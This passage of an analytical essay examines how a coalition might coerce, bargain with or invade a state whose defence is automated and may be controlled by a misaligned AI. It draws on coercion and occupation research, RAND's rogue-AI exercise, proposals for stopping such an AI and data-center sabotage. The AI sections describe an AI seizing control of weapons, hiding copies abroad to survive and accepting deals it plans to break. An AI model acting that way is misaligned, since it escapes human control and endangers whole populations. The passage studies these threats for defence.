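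Pape's critics attacked both his method and his conclusion. Barry Watts, a defense analyst, argued that wars are too complicated for Pape's categories and statistics. John Warden, the air force colonel whose ideas shaped the 1991 bombing of Iraq, replied that precise simultaneous strikes can paralyze a state as a system, which earlier bombers could not do. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman objected to judging air power on its own, because it nearly always works together with other pressures. Their example was Kosovo in 1999. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave up the province after 78 days of bombing, but he had also lost Russian support and heard talk of a ground invasion.

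A later statistical test mostly supported Pape. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter extended the record to 1999 and found that coercion succeeds more often when the target's forces are vulnerable, but that civilian vulnerability makes no measurable difference. The war against Iran is also some evidence against Warden's theory, since the attackers had the precision and surprise it requires.

These studies mostly concern demands that a government could accept and survive. Milošević lost Kosovo but stayed in office for another 16 months. A ruler told to leave stands to lose power and possibly his life, so the damage must be enormous to outweigh that loss. Denial is also harder, because the ruler's plan may be to outlast the attacker. In Iran, the attackers sank the navy but did not stop the drones, missiles and small boats that kept the strait closed.

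Punishing civilians would work even less well against an automated state. Its ruler doesn't need them to work or fight, so their suffering would put little pressure on the ruler to concede. Denial remains possible if the coalition can destroy machines faster than the factories replace them.

### What follows when outsiders replace a government

If a coalition did remove the ruler, a new government would have to take over. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied 70 cases from the 20th century in which outsiders replaced a government. On average, the target countries did not become more democratic as a result. Replacing only the leader did little to promote democracy, and sponsoring elections or other new institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had previous experience of representative government. West Germany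 and Japan met these conditions reasonably well, while Afghanistan and Iraq didn't.

In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes later examined about 120 forced changes of leader over two centuries and found that they raise the risk of civil war and of a violent end for the new leader. One reason is that the old army breaks up and its soldiers take their weapons home. Another is that the new leader must please both the foreign sponsor and the population, who often want opposite things.

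The main difficulty with this research is that outsiders tend to intervene in countries that are already in trouble. Downes and Monten tried to correct for this by comparing targets with similar countries, but no comparison captures everything that made a country a target. In 2008, Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter reached a more favorable result on a different question, finding that peace between countries lasts longer after a war if the winner imposes a new government on the loser.

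For a coalition worried about a dangerous AI, lasting peace might be enough, even if democracy would be better. The effect of an automated military on the risk of civil war is hard to predict. It leaves no defeated soldiers to take their rifles home and join a militia, but anyone who gets control of a depot of robots has an army, and the new government might have no loyal force of its own to stop them.

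### Four ways bombing is supposed to bring down a ruler

People who expect bombing to topple a government usually expect it to happen in one of four ways, all of which depend on people other than the ruler.

Bombing could most directly remove a government by convincing its generals that the war is lost, so that they remove the ruler or change sides. This is hard even in a losing war, as German officers found when they tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. A ruler defended by machines has few generals to fear, but somebody may still hold the passwords or maintain the command software. An engineer with that access could do more harm than any general by switching off an army. The coalition would therefore have fewer people to win over, and each would be more valuable to it. The ruler would have strong reason to watch them closely or give their work to an AI.

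A misaligned AI has no generals to turn against it, and copies of it that share its goals have little reason to turn on one another. If the defense runs on several different AI systems, the coalition could make a separate offer to one of them, although nobody knows whether that would work.

Desertion has the best record of the four, at least on a battlefield. After more than five weeks of bombing in 1991, many Iraqi soldiers in and around Kuwait had left their units, and tens of thousands more surrendered when the ground attack began. Machines don't desert, whoever controls them, and the nearest equivalent is a fault or a hack that stops them from working.

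Elites, including officials, business owners and relatives of the ruler, may also decide that keeping the ruler in power does them too much harm. In July 1943, two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily and days after they first bombed Rome, Italy's Fascist Grand Council voted against Mussolini, and the king had him arrested. In Venezuela in January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro themselves, and Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over under American pressure, without an occupation. Both cases depended on people inside the system who could take control and make others obey.

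Under a ruler with loyal machines, such people may hold titles but no power, because the ruler can seize their property or do without them. If the ruler died, the outcome would depend on whom the machines were instructed to obey next, and a coalition might find nobody to fill Rodríguez's role. A misaligned AI would have no human elite, though it might use officials as a front. If one of them fled and revealed who was really in charge, other governments might finally agree to act, but the defense would keep working.

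The last route is a popular uprising. It usually succeeds when the security forces refuse to shoot, as many Serbian police did in October 2000, when crowds forced Milošević out over a stolen election. In Iraq in 1991, Shiites and Kurds rose up after the bombing ended, encouraged by President George H. W. Bush, but units still loyal to Saddam Hussein crushed them.

Automation removes the chance that security forces will refuse orders to shoot protesters, whether a ruler or an AI is in control, and either could also threaten the population directly. This matters less where the human forces were already loyal. Iran's security forces did shoot protesters, so machines would have changed less there than in Serbia. Bombing can still help an uprising by destroying the machines that suppress it, but the coalition would have to destroy most of those near the cities, and keep replacements away, before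 unarmed people had a chance of succeeding.

### Deterring or bargaining with the controller

A controller without generals or a public to worry about may still want to survive. The coalition could then threaten the controller's survival or, perhaps more usefully, offer to guarantee it.

James Fearon's bargaining theory of war gives a way to estimate which deals both sides would accept. Suppose the controller has a 70% chance of surviving a war and would lose 10% of everything it has in the fighting. It should accept any deal that leaves it more than 60% of its present position. If the coalition's losses would be as large, it should prefer any deal that leaves the controller less than 80% to a war. Both sides should therefore accept a deal between 60% and 80%, for example one in which the controller keeps its territory but gives up its long-range drones. A demand that the controller give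 up everything is far outside that range.

However, the figures change. If the factories raise the controller's chance of survival to 90% next year, it will want at least 80%, and it may break a deal that gave it 70%. The coalition will also be tempted to break the deal once the controller has given up its weapons. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides would prefer a deal. Inspections of factories and data centers would help, as would a deal that limits growth by capping chips or electricity.

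The coalition can threaten a human ruler's life, or offer safe exile with money and family. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders who expect prison or death after a defeat have reason to keep fighting even when they are losing. An offer of exile works only if the ruler trusts it, and the ruler may have little reason to trust a promise from several governments, each of which can change at the next election.

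The coalition may not know what a misaligned AI wants. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves, because they can't pursue a goal once they have been shut down. By that reasoning, the coalition can deter such an AI by threatening to destroy it. But the AI may care only that some copy survives to pursue the goal, and if it has hidden one abroad, bombing its data centers threatens its hold on power but not its survival.

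The AI's goal might also be easy to satisfy. If it wants computing power for some harmless purpose, the coalition could offer it a guaranteed supply in exchange for control of the weapons. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that if AI systems could own property and enforce contracts, they would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. But their argument concerns AI systems that are subject to human law, and no court could force an AI that already controls an army to keep its side of a deal.

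Patience makes a deal with an AI particularly risky, because an AI that doesn't age and expects to grow stronger can accept bad terms now and break them in 20 years. Its patience should also make it careful, since it has a very long future to lose. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the coalition can monitor the AI, because an AI that expects to get caught gains little by waiting.

### Occupying a country defended by robots

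If threats and bargaining fail, the coalition has to occupy the country or accept that the controller will stay. Military planners usually estimate the size of an occupation force from the country's population. James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) popularized the method, and the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 troops and police per 1,000 people. John McGrath's study of past operations, *Boots on the Ground* (2006), suggested about 13 per 1,000.

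| Basis for the estimate | Per 1,000 people | Country of 10 million | Country of 90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | 22,000 | 198,000 |
| McGrath's study | 13.3 | 133,000 | 1.2 million |
| Counterinsurgency manual, low end | 20 | 200,000 | 1.8 million |
| Counterinsurgency manual, high end | 25 | 250,000 | 2.3 million |

Iran has about 90 million people, so an occupying force with one soldier for every 50 residents would number 1.8 million. If an army can keep a third of its troops in the country at any time, it would need 5.4 million in total. The US military has about 1.3 million active-duty members. This helps explain why nobody seriously proposed occupying Iran.

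The ratios are rough. Jeffrey Friedman's study of 171 counterinsurgency campaigns found that larger forces do somewhat better but that no particular ratio separates success from failure. The manual's figure also includes local forces, which often supply many of the personnel. If the ruler had replaced the police with machines, the coalition would have few trained police to put back to work.

More fundamentally, the ratios fit robots badly because robots don't depend on the population. Planners count inhabitants because insurgents live among them and get recruits, food and information from them. The number of robots depends on how many survived the invasion and how many the hidden workshops still make. A harsh search of a village therefore doesn't add to it, though it may create new insurgents.

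Clearing the remaining machines would be like clearing mines that can move and shoot. Suppose 100,000 machines are still active, and the coalition has 5,000 search teams of ten people, each of which destroys one machine every five days. Together the teams destroy 1,000 machines a day and finish in 100 days. If hidden workshops make 500 new machines a day, the teams need 200 days, and if the workshops make 1,000 a day, the teams never finish. These figures understate the time needed, because the last machines are harder to find than the first and the teams would suffer losses.

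The coalition would still need people to police the cities, run the courts and restore the water supply. If the inhabitants welcome it, the German figure of 2.2 per 1,000 may be enough. The size of the force would then depend mostly on the number of robots, and it could shrink quickly once they were gone or the coalition had captured the system that commands them. If the inhabitants also resist, the coalition would need enough troops to fight the robots and control the population at the same time.

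### If the defended state has nuclear weapons

No country has ever invaded a nuclear-armed state to overthrow its government, but several have attacked one for smaller aims. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 to regain territory, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. These attacks show that a nuclear arsenal doesn't prevent every conventional attack, and none of them led to a nuclear strike. But a ruler facing overthrow has much less reason to refrain from using nuclear weapons than one who might lose only some territory.

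A coalition could try to destroy the arsenal first. If the state has 100 warheads and each has an independent 95% chance of being destroyed, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.6%. At 99% per warhead, the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%. Even at 99.9%, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. Submarines and mobile launchers make such rates very hard to reach with conventional weapons, and the defender may launch its warheads before the attack is over.

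Conventional strikes could also start a nuclear war that neither side wants. Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that a conventional air campaign can damage the radars and communications that a nuclear force relies on, leading the defender to use its arsenal for fear of losing it. The attacks that work best against an automated defense, such as jamming its links and bombing its command centers, are the ones most likely to cause this fear. Killing the ruler might not prevent a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a surviving crew could launch its missiles after the leadership was dead, and an automated state could build a similar system that needs no crew.

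A misaligned AI that wants to survive has reason not to start a nuclear exchange, because it needs power stations and chip factories that retaliation would destroy. It would have less reason to care about the people living around them. It might also not control the arsenal at first, since nuclear states generally require several people to take part in a launch. Once the AI controlled the arsenal, a coalition could still disable a few chosen systems, enforce a blockade or bargain, but trying to remove the AI would risk the coalition's own cities.

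## Exercises, feasibility studies and written scenarios

Only a few works pit people directly against automated or AI-directed forces, and none of the works below covers an invasion of an automated state. They can't show who would win such a war, but they show where officials and analysts run out of good options.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 RAND began running a two-hour exercise in which cars, drones and robots across the United States attack people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs. The 50 participants, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, played the president's senior national security advisers. The last run was the only one in which every participant was an official.

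The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own did it. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

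Participants had the most trouble deciding who was responsible, because their preferred responses to the possible attackers conflicted. If it was China, they would have treated the attack as an act of war and tried to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centers and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

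In RAND's script, the answer came after a week, but real governments can take much longer. The destructive malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine in June 2017, and the United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018. An arms industry that doubled every three months would grow almost sixfold in that time.

A coalition facing an automated state would know which country the drones came from, but it might not know whether the ruler or an AI was giving the orders. Without knowing, it could waste time offering exile to a ruler who is not in control, or hunting for copies of an AI that is not in control. Who is in control could also determine which governments join the coalition. A government that would defend an allied ruler might help remove an AI that had displaced that ruler, if it believed the evidence.

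Participants also wanted to switch off the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. The government would need help from the companies that build and run them, some of which are foreign. A few participants suggested physical off switches, in case an AI had already compromised the machine. In two runs, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect robots, which might remove a threat or wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

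Once they knew about the AI, all four groups wanted to attack it, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible. They mostly asked for things a government would have to prepare beforehand, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis.

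The participants' pessimism is weak evidence about an intervention, because it depends on how far the script had let the AI spread. Their recommendations in the first half could not change what happened in the second, and nobody judged whether their plans would have worked. The exercise is better evidence about what a government would lack in a real crisis. It also suggests that an automated state with good hackers could attack a coalition's own vehicles, power stations and water supply, a danger the coalition might overlook while planning a war abroad.

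### Ways to stop a rogue AI, worldwide or in one state

Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's organizers, then looked more closely at how to attack such an AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* considers an AI that has spread around the world, can run without human maintenance, and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. It covers only methods that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

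The most drastic method is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The damage is hard to predict because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and the only real test would be to try it. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people need to keep fighting, and the detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

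Vermeer lists four conditions for using an electromagnetic pulse against the AI. The pulse must damage enough of the electronics, the United States must have enough suitable weapons, the attack must harm the AI more than it harms humanity, and it must not provoke nuclear retaliation. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

Shutting down the internet looks less destructive but would also be very hard. The network has more than 1,500 exchange points, where companies exchange traffic, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer judges that nobody could physically disconnect them all in time. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic may be more feasible, but a capable AI might manage without them. Power companies, banks and armed forces use the same network, so a shutdown would severely harm people. Even a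 complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools are more likely to work than the other two methods, though nobody has built them for this purpose. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter might need a lot of independence to compete with its target, which would increase the risk of people losing control of it too. But its makers could give it whole data centers, an advantage over a rogue AI that has to steal computing power from scattered machines.

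The options look different if the AI is in only one state.

| Method | AI spread worldwide | AI confined to one state |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Uncertain effect, enormous harm and a risk of nuclear war | Fewer detonations, but still a nuclear attack |
| Internet shutdown | Nearly impossible to complete, and harms everyone | Cutting foreign links is more feasible, but domestic networks keep working |
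| Specialized AI tools | Speculative, with more computing power than the target | Still speculative, and the target has its own data centers |
| Cutting power or bombing data centers | Too many places to reach | Feasible where the attacker knows the sites |

Vermeer does not assess the last row because it is hard to do on a global scale, but notes that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a pulse if the attacker has specific targets. An intervention has such targets, and a nuclear pulse would not be conventional force.

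Iran's government showed that a country can be isolated from the internet when it cut off most of its population for about a week in November 2019 to suppress protests. This would be more difficult for outsiders, who would have to block cables through neighboring countries as well as satellite links. Isolating the country would make it harder for an AI to send copies of itself abroad or direct any already there. It would have little effect on an army that gets its orders over domestic cables, and it would close some of the routes the coalition's hackers might use to get in.

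Hunter/killer AI would lose its main advantage against an AI that runs a state, because such an AI doesn't have to steal computing power. Hunter/killer AI could also spread beyond its target. The NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine, but it disabled company computers around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

All of this assumes that no copy of the AI has left the country. If one has, the coalition could win the war and still face a smaller version of the worldwide problem.

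Vermeer calls the paper preliminary, and it contains no tests. It is more convincing about what would fail than about what would work, because each method would fail if any one of its several assumptions were false.

### Sabotaging an AI before it has an army

Bombing data centers would achieve more before an AI controls weapons than afterward. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang co-founded the AI company Scale AI.

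Hendrycks and his co-authors call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from seeking a decisive lead in AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, move on to attacks on power and cooling, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They consider it impractical to protect data centers by burying them.

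The timing of an attack matters because training an AI takes far more computing power in one place than running a copy of it. Suppose a state trains an AI across ten sites that must all work together, and an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each site. The attack has a 99.9% chance of interrupting the training, because destroying one site is enough. If the training is already finished and each site holds a complete copy, the same attack has about a 0.1% chance of destroying every copy.

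The attacker gains less from interrupting the training than one would expect from these figures, because developers save their progress regularly and can resume elsewhere. Sabotage would therefore only delay the training, though the delay could be long if the chips were hard to replace.

Many of the machines in the field carry their own computers. A drone that recognizes targets with a $100 onboard computer keeps flying after a data center burns down, and a missile launcher with standing orders keeps firing. The data centers might plan campaigns, learn from the fighting and produce software updates. Destroying the data centers would leave the army stuck with its current tactics, but the coalition would gain little from that in the first weeks of an invasion.

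Some defenses would be only partly centralized, with drones that steer themselves but get their targets from central servers. The coalition would need to know which functions ran on the drones and which on the servers before it could estimate how much a strike on a data center would weaken the defense.

Critics of MAIM doubt the threat would work as deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM would have a state strike a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the attacker risks a nuclear war to prevent a danger it can't be sure of.

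David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a line both sides can recognize. Outsiders may not be able to tell when an AI begins to improve itself with little human help, and by then it may be too late to stop it. A state that doesn't know how far its rival has got can't time its sabotage well. The attribution problem in RAND's exercise is similar.

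Mueller has since helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new weapons, without trying to slow AI progress. This avoids starting a war over a data center. But if these measures fail to keep up with a state whose robot factories are growing quickly, intervening later would be harder than early sabotage would have been.

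### Iran's attacks on data centers

Iran hit data centers on the second day of the 2026 war. Amazon said the attackers directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

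The strikes damaged buildings, disrupted their power supply and knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region. Amazon keeps the zones separate so that customers can spread their services across them and survive the loss of one. This works well against a fire or a power failure, but an enemy can hit two zones on the same morning. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

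*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud and has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The military effect of the strikes is unclear, but they can't have slowed the bombing much, given its pace in the first days of the war.

The attack shows that a state will strike data centers in wartime and that drones can put them out of action. It provides little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project, because Iran was already under heavy attack. Amazon's buildings were ordinary commercial sites, whereas an automated state could surround its data centers with guard drones and keep copies of its command software elsewhere. The attack is more directly relevant to the coalition, whose own software may run in buildings that the defender's drones can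 reach.

### A fully autonomous army against a conventional one

*Drone Wars Endgame*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2024, describes a scenario in which a fully autonomous army invades a country defended by modern conventional forces. In a conventional intervention, the autonomous army would be defending, which should make its task easier. The essay predicts that dug-in forces would have a large advantage when two drone armies of similar strength meet.

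The imaginary army consists entirely of flying machines. Small scouts find targets. Other drones explode on impact, fire sniper rifles or launch anti-tank missiles, and larger ones bring fuel and ammunition and recharge the rest. They communicate by narrow laser beams, which are hard to jam, and can keep fighting if they lose contact. Nearly every drone costs less than the missile needed to shoot it down. Even a supply drone might cost $100,000, while many of the missiles that aircraft carry cost about $1 million.

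According to the essay, soldiers in the open would have no chance. Drones would blind the sensors of an armored vehicle fitted with an anti-drone gun or laser, while missiles came from several directions at once to destroy it. The invaders would leave the upper air to the enemy, because bombs would miss small moving targets and missiles would cost more than the drones they hit.

#### Guns and swarms

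Commenters on *Drone Wars Endgame* disputed almost every part of this. One argued that radar-guided guns like the Phalanx, which protects warships from missiles, would easily shoot the drones down. The essay had dismissed guns because a drone one kilometer away, flying at 200 kilometers an hour, moves about 50 meters before a bullet arrives. But a good gun aims ahead of a moving target, so only the drone's changes of speed and direction matter:

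distance from the predicted path = ½ × acceleration × (flight time)²

A bullet at 1,200 meters per second takes 0.83 seconds to cover a kilometer. Another commenter estimated that a drone heavy enough to carry a powerful rifle could accelerate at about 1 g, or 9.8 meters per second squared. At that rate, the drone would be about 3.4 meters from where the gunner expected when the bullet arrived. The essay's figure of 50 meters is therefore far too high, and the half meter suggested by the gun's supporter is too low. A dodge of 3.4 meters would avoid many single bullets but might not protect the drone from a shell that bursts nearby.

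A defender of the essay answered that a swarm could overwhelm the guns. If the approaching drones are in view for five seconds, and each of three guns needs a quarter of a second per drone, the guns can destroy 60, so the attacker sends 70. At $100,000 each, the drones cost $7 million, while the three Abrams tanks in the example cost $72 million at the commenter's price. The result depends heavily on terrain, since the guns could destroy 120 drones if they had a clear view for ten seconds.

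The essay's December 9, 2025 update concedes that guns could work if their radars were farther back, especially for a defender who places them where they have a clear view. This would make an intervention harder, because the automated state would hold the prepared positions.

#### Aircraft and supplies

Aircraft are a more serious problem for the imaginary army. A commenter pointed out that aircraft could destroy the supply drones from 40,000 feet and wait for the other drones to run out of power. The author suggested decoys and low flight along roads, but the commenter replied that spinning rotors stand out on an aircraft's radar. By December 2025 the author agreed that glide bombs were still effective.

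The war against Iran supports part of each position, because American control of the air there depended on altitude. An automated defender would also need supply drones less than an invader would, because it can store ammunition and charged batteries where it expects to fight.

#### Onboard computing

In 2024 one supporter of the essay thought a drone would need several H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centers, to recognize and analyze a tank. At $25,000 each, these would cost far more than the drone. The supporter therefore proposed a large "mother drone" that would carry the chips, make a plan and give each small drone a route and a target. In the 2025 update, the author still doubted that onboard AI would fully replace human pilots and fiber-optic cables, because the processors were expensive.

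Russia's use of cheap hobbyist computers in 2026 has since weakened this objection, at least for guidance and simple targets. Coordinating a large attack could still require more computing than a small drone can carry. If a mother drone had to do that work, a coalition would gain more by shooting it down than by shooting down dozens of small ones.

#### What remained after the revisions

The update also dropped much of the original design. Sniper drones had not caught on, blinding a vehicle's sensors probably wouldn't work, and missile-launching drones looked obsolete. The plan for attacking armored vehicles had used all three, but the author noted that ordinary first-person-view drones could now destroy tanks, so the conclusion about armor still held. The update put more weight on drone boats, ground robots and on control of space, which might one day let a state strike infrastructure from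 orbit.

The essay contains no simulation, and its author told a commenter that it was more an invitation to think about physical limits than a claim to know the details. Its predictions about particular weapons have held up poorly after less than two years, which is a reason to distrust detailed forecasts of this kind, including those that favor the coalition. The general argument that cheap machines would make it very dangerous for people to cross open ground has held up better, and the war in Ukraine supports it independently.

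#### Holding ground and calling off the machines

Some of the comments apply more directly to an intervention than the essay does. One commenter objected that drones can't occupy territory, because an occupier needs people to enforce its rule and gather information. In an intervention, the coalition would face this problem, since the defending machines only have to inflict enough losses to make it withdraw.

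Another commenter imagined shells that scatter thousands of networked mines, which would react to people or vehicles but not to drones passing overhead. Others replied that uncrewed clearing vehicles with spare motors and batteries could survive many hits. The coalition could send these vehicles ahead of its troops, but it would have to clear mines faster than the defender could fire new ones into the same area.

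The commenters also discussed how to stop an enemy from sending the machines false orders. Each message could carry a digital signature that a drone checks before it obeys. One commenter suggested that every group of drones generate its own secret key and keep no copy elsewhere, so a captured headquarters would not contain the keys needed to forge a shutdown order. A ruler who wanted to surrender would then be unable to order the drones to stop either, unless the designers had given them another way to recognize a genuine order.

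## Law and history: civilians as shields or hostages

The controller of a fully automated defense can still use the state's civilians against an attacker, either as human shields or as hostages. A human shield is a civilian whose presence protects a military target because the attacker doesn't want to kill the civilian when striking it. A hostage is someone the controller itself threatens to harm if the attack continues.

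| | Shield | Hostage |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller does | Puts or keeps civilians near a target | Threatens to harm civilians unless the attack stops |
| Succeeds when | The attacker knows they are there, wants to spare them and has no other good way to hit the target | The attacker wants to spare them, believes the threat and believes that stopping will save them |
| Fails when | The attacker doesn't know, values the target more, or finds a safer time or weapon | The controller seems likely to harm them anyway, or the attacker can free them first |

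Suppose a ruler threatens to kill 100,000 people. If the coalition thinks there is a 60% chance the ruler will do it if the attack continues and a 5% chance if it stops, then stopping saves 55,000 lives on average. If it thinks the chance would still be 50% after stopping, then stopping saves only 10,000. A reputation for massacres makes the ruler's threat more believable, but it also gives the coalition more reason to doubt a promise to spare people.

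Bosnian Serb forces used UN peacekeepers as both hostages and shields in May 1995. After NATO aircraft bombed Serb ammunition depots, the Serbs seized nearly 400 peacekeepers and chained some to likely targets. The bombing stopped, and the Serbs freed the peacekeepers in June. The UN then withdrew exposed units from Serb-held territory. When NATO began a much larger bombing campaign in late August, the Serbs had few peacekeepers left to seize.

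### What the law requires of each side

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids states from using the presence or movement of civilians to shield military targets. It also says that one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties, so an attacker still has to take account of the civilians being used as shields.

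Article 57 sets out those duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and give a warning when circumstances permit. Under the rule of proportionality, they must call off an attack if they can expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

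Article 58 also requires defenders to move civilians away from military targets and to avoid placing such targets in crowded areas, as far as is feasible. UN experts urged Iran to do something similar by relocating detainees from prisons near the bombing, according to ReliefWeb. This duty would be easier for an automated state to meet than for most, because drones don't need barracks near a town. If the state put launchers in schoolyards anyway, its ruler would have a weak case that no other site was feasible.

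The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use civilians as shields, to take hostages, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be "clearly excessive". The word "clearly" makes this last crime harder to prove than a breach of the Protocol. A ruler who shields launchers with the country's own citizens violates the ban on human shields. A threat to kill those citizens is harder to classify as hostage-taking, because the Geneva rule behind that crime mostly protects people who are not nationals of the state that holds them. Killing them in large numbers would be a crime against humanity.

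Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol or joined the court. The United States accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Enforcement still falls mostly to its own officers and courts.

Lawyers disagree about whether people who choose to shield a target, as Serbs did on Belgrade's bridges in 1999, lose their protection from attack. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argues that voluntary shields do take a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a narrower view in its 2009 guidance. It said that people who physically block soldiers may be taking part, but that people on a bridge are not, because they can't stop a bomb and only make it harder to justify dropping one. The US Defense Department's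 *Law of War Manual* suggested in 2015 that harm to human shields need not make an attack disproportionate, but dropped this position in 2016 after criticism. The dispute may matter little against a dictatorship, since a pilot can't tell a volunteer from someone whose family the police have threatened.

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. It lets an attacker destroy food that only the enemy's armed forces will eat, but that exception would never apply to an army of machines, which needs no food. A coalition could still blockade chips and batteries. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, says a blockading force must let food through if the population is short of it.

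### A power station that supplies a city and a drone factory

Suppose a power station is the only source of electricity for a city of one million people and a factory that builds 500 drones a day. A strike on the turbine hall would shut the station for 60 days.

The coalition must first decide whether the station is a lawful target. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, a target must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage at the time. The station probably qualifies because of the factory, but the coalition must still weigh the harm to the city.

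The strike would prevent the factory from building 30,000 drones. If eight in every 1,000 residents die in a normal year, about 22 people die each day. If the blackout raises the death rate by 5% because water pumps, refrigerators and medical equipment stop working, about 66 more people die over the 60 days, in addition to any station workers the missiles kill. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must consider such indirect effects, but a planner who can foresee deaths in hospitals has little excuse for leaving them out.

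The coalition may be able to strike a small substation that feeds only the factory. Suppose each strike would stop production for ten days and kill two people. Six strikes would then stop production for the same 60 days and kill 12 people instead of 66. If the coalition can carry out all six, Article 57 requires it to choose the substation. But if guard drones would defeat the later strikes, the substation no longer offers a similar military advantage, and the coalition has to judge the attack on the main station on its own.

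Whether the strike is proportionate then depends on what the 30,000 drones would have done. If the defender launches 500 a day and has none in storage, the strike leaves the front without these drones for two months, and many commanders would call 66 deaths proportionate. If the depots hold a 90-day supply and the coalition expects to win within a month, the missing drones would never have reached the front, and even a few dozen deaths would be excessive.

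No treaty sets how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so reasonable officers can disagree about close cases. The International Criminal Court has shown it will take up extreme ones. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defense minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that, even where an installation might have been a military target, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

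A coalition that needs to cut power to a factory or radar for only one night has less destructive options. In May 1999, NATO dropped carbon filaments that short-circuited Serbian switchyards. Most of the country lost power, but engineers restored much of it within a day.

### Iraq's foreign hostages in 1990

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein prevented thousands of foreigners from leaving the two countries. Iraq moved hundreds of them to power stations, dams, refineries and weapons plants. They were shields, because American bombing of those sites might have killed them, and hostages, because Iraq decided how to treat them and when to let them go.

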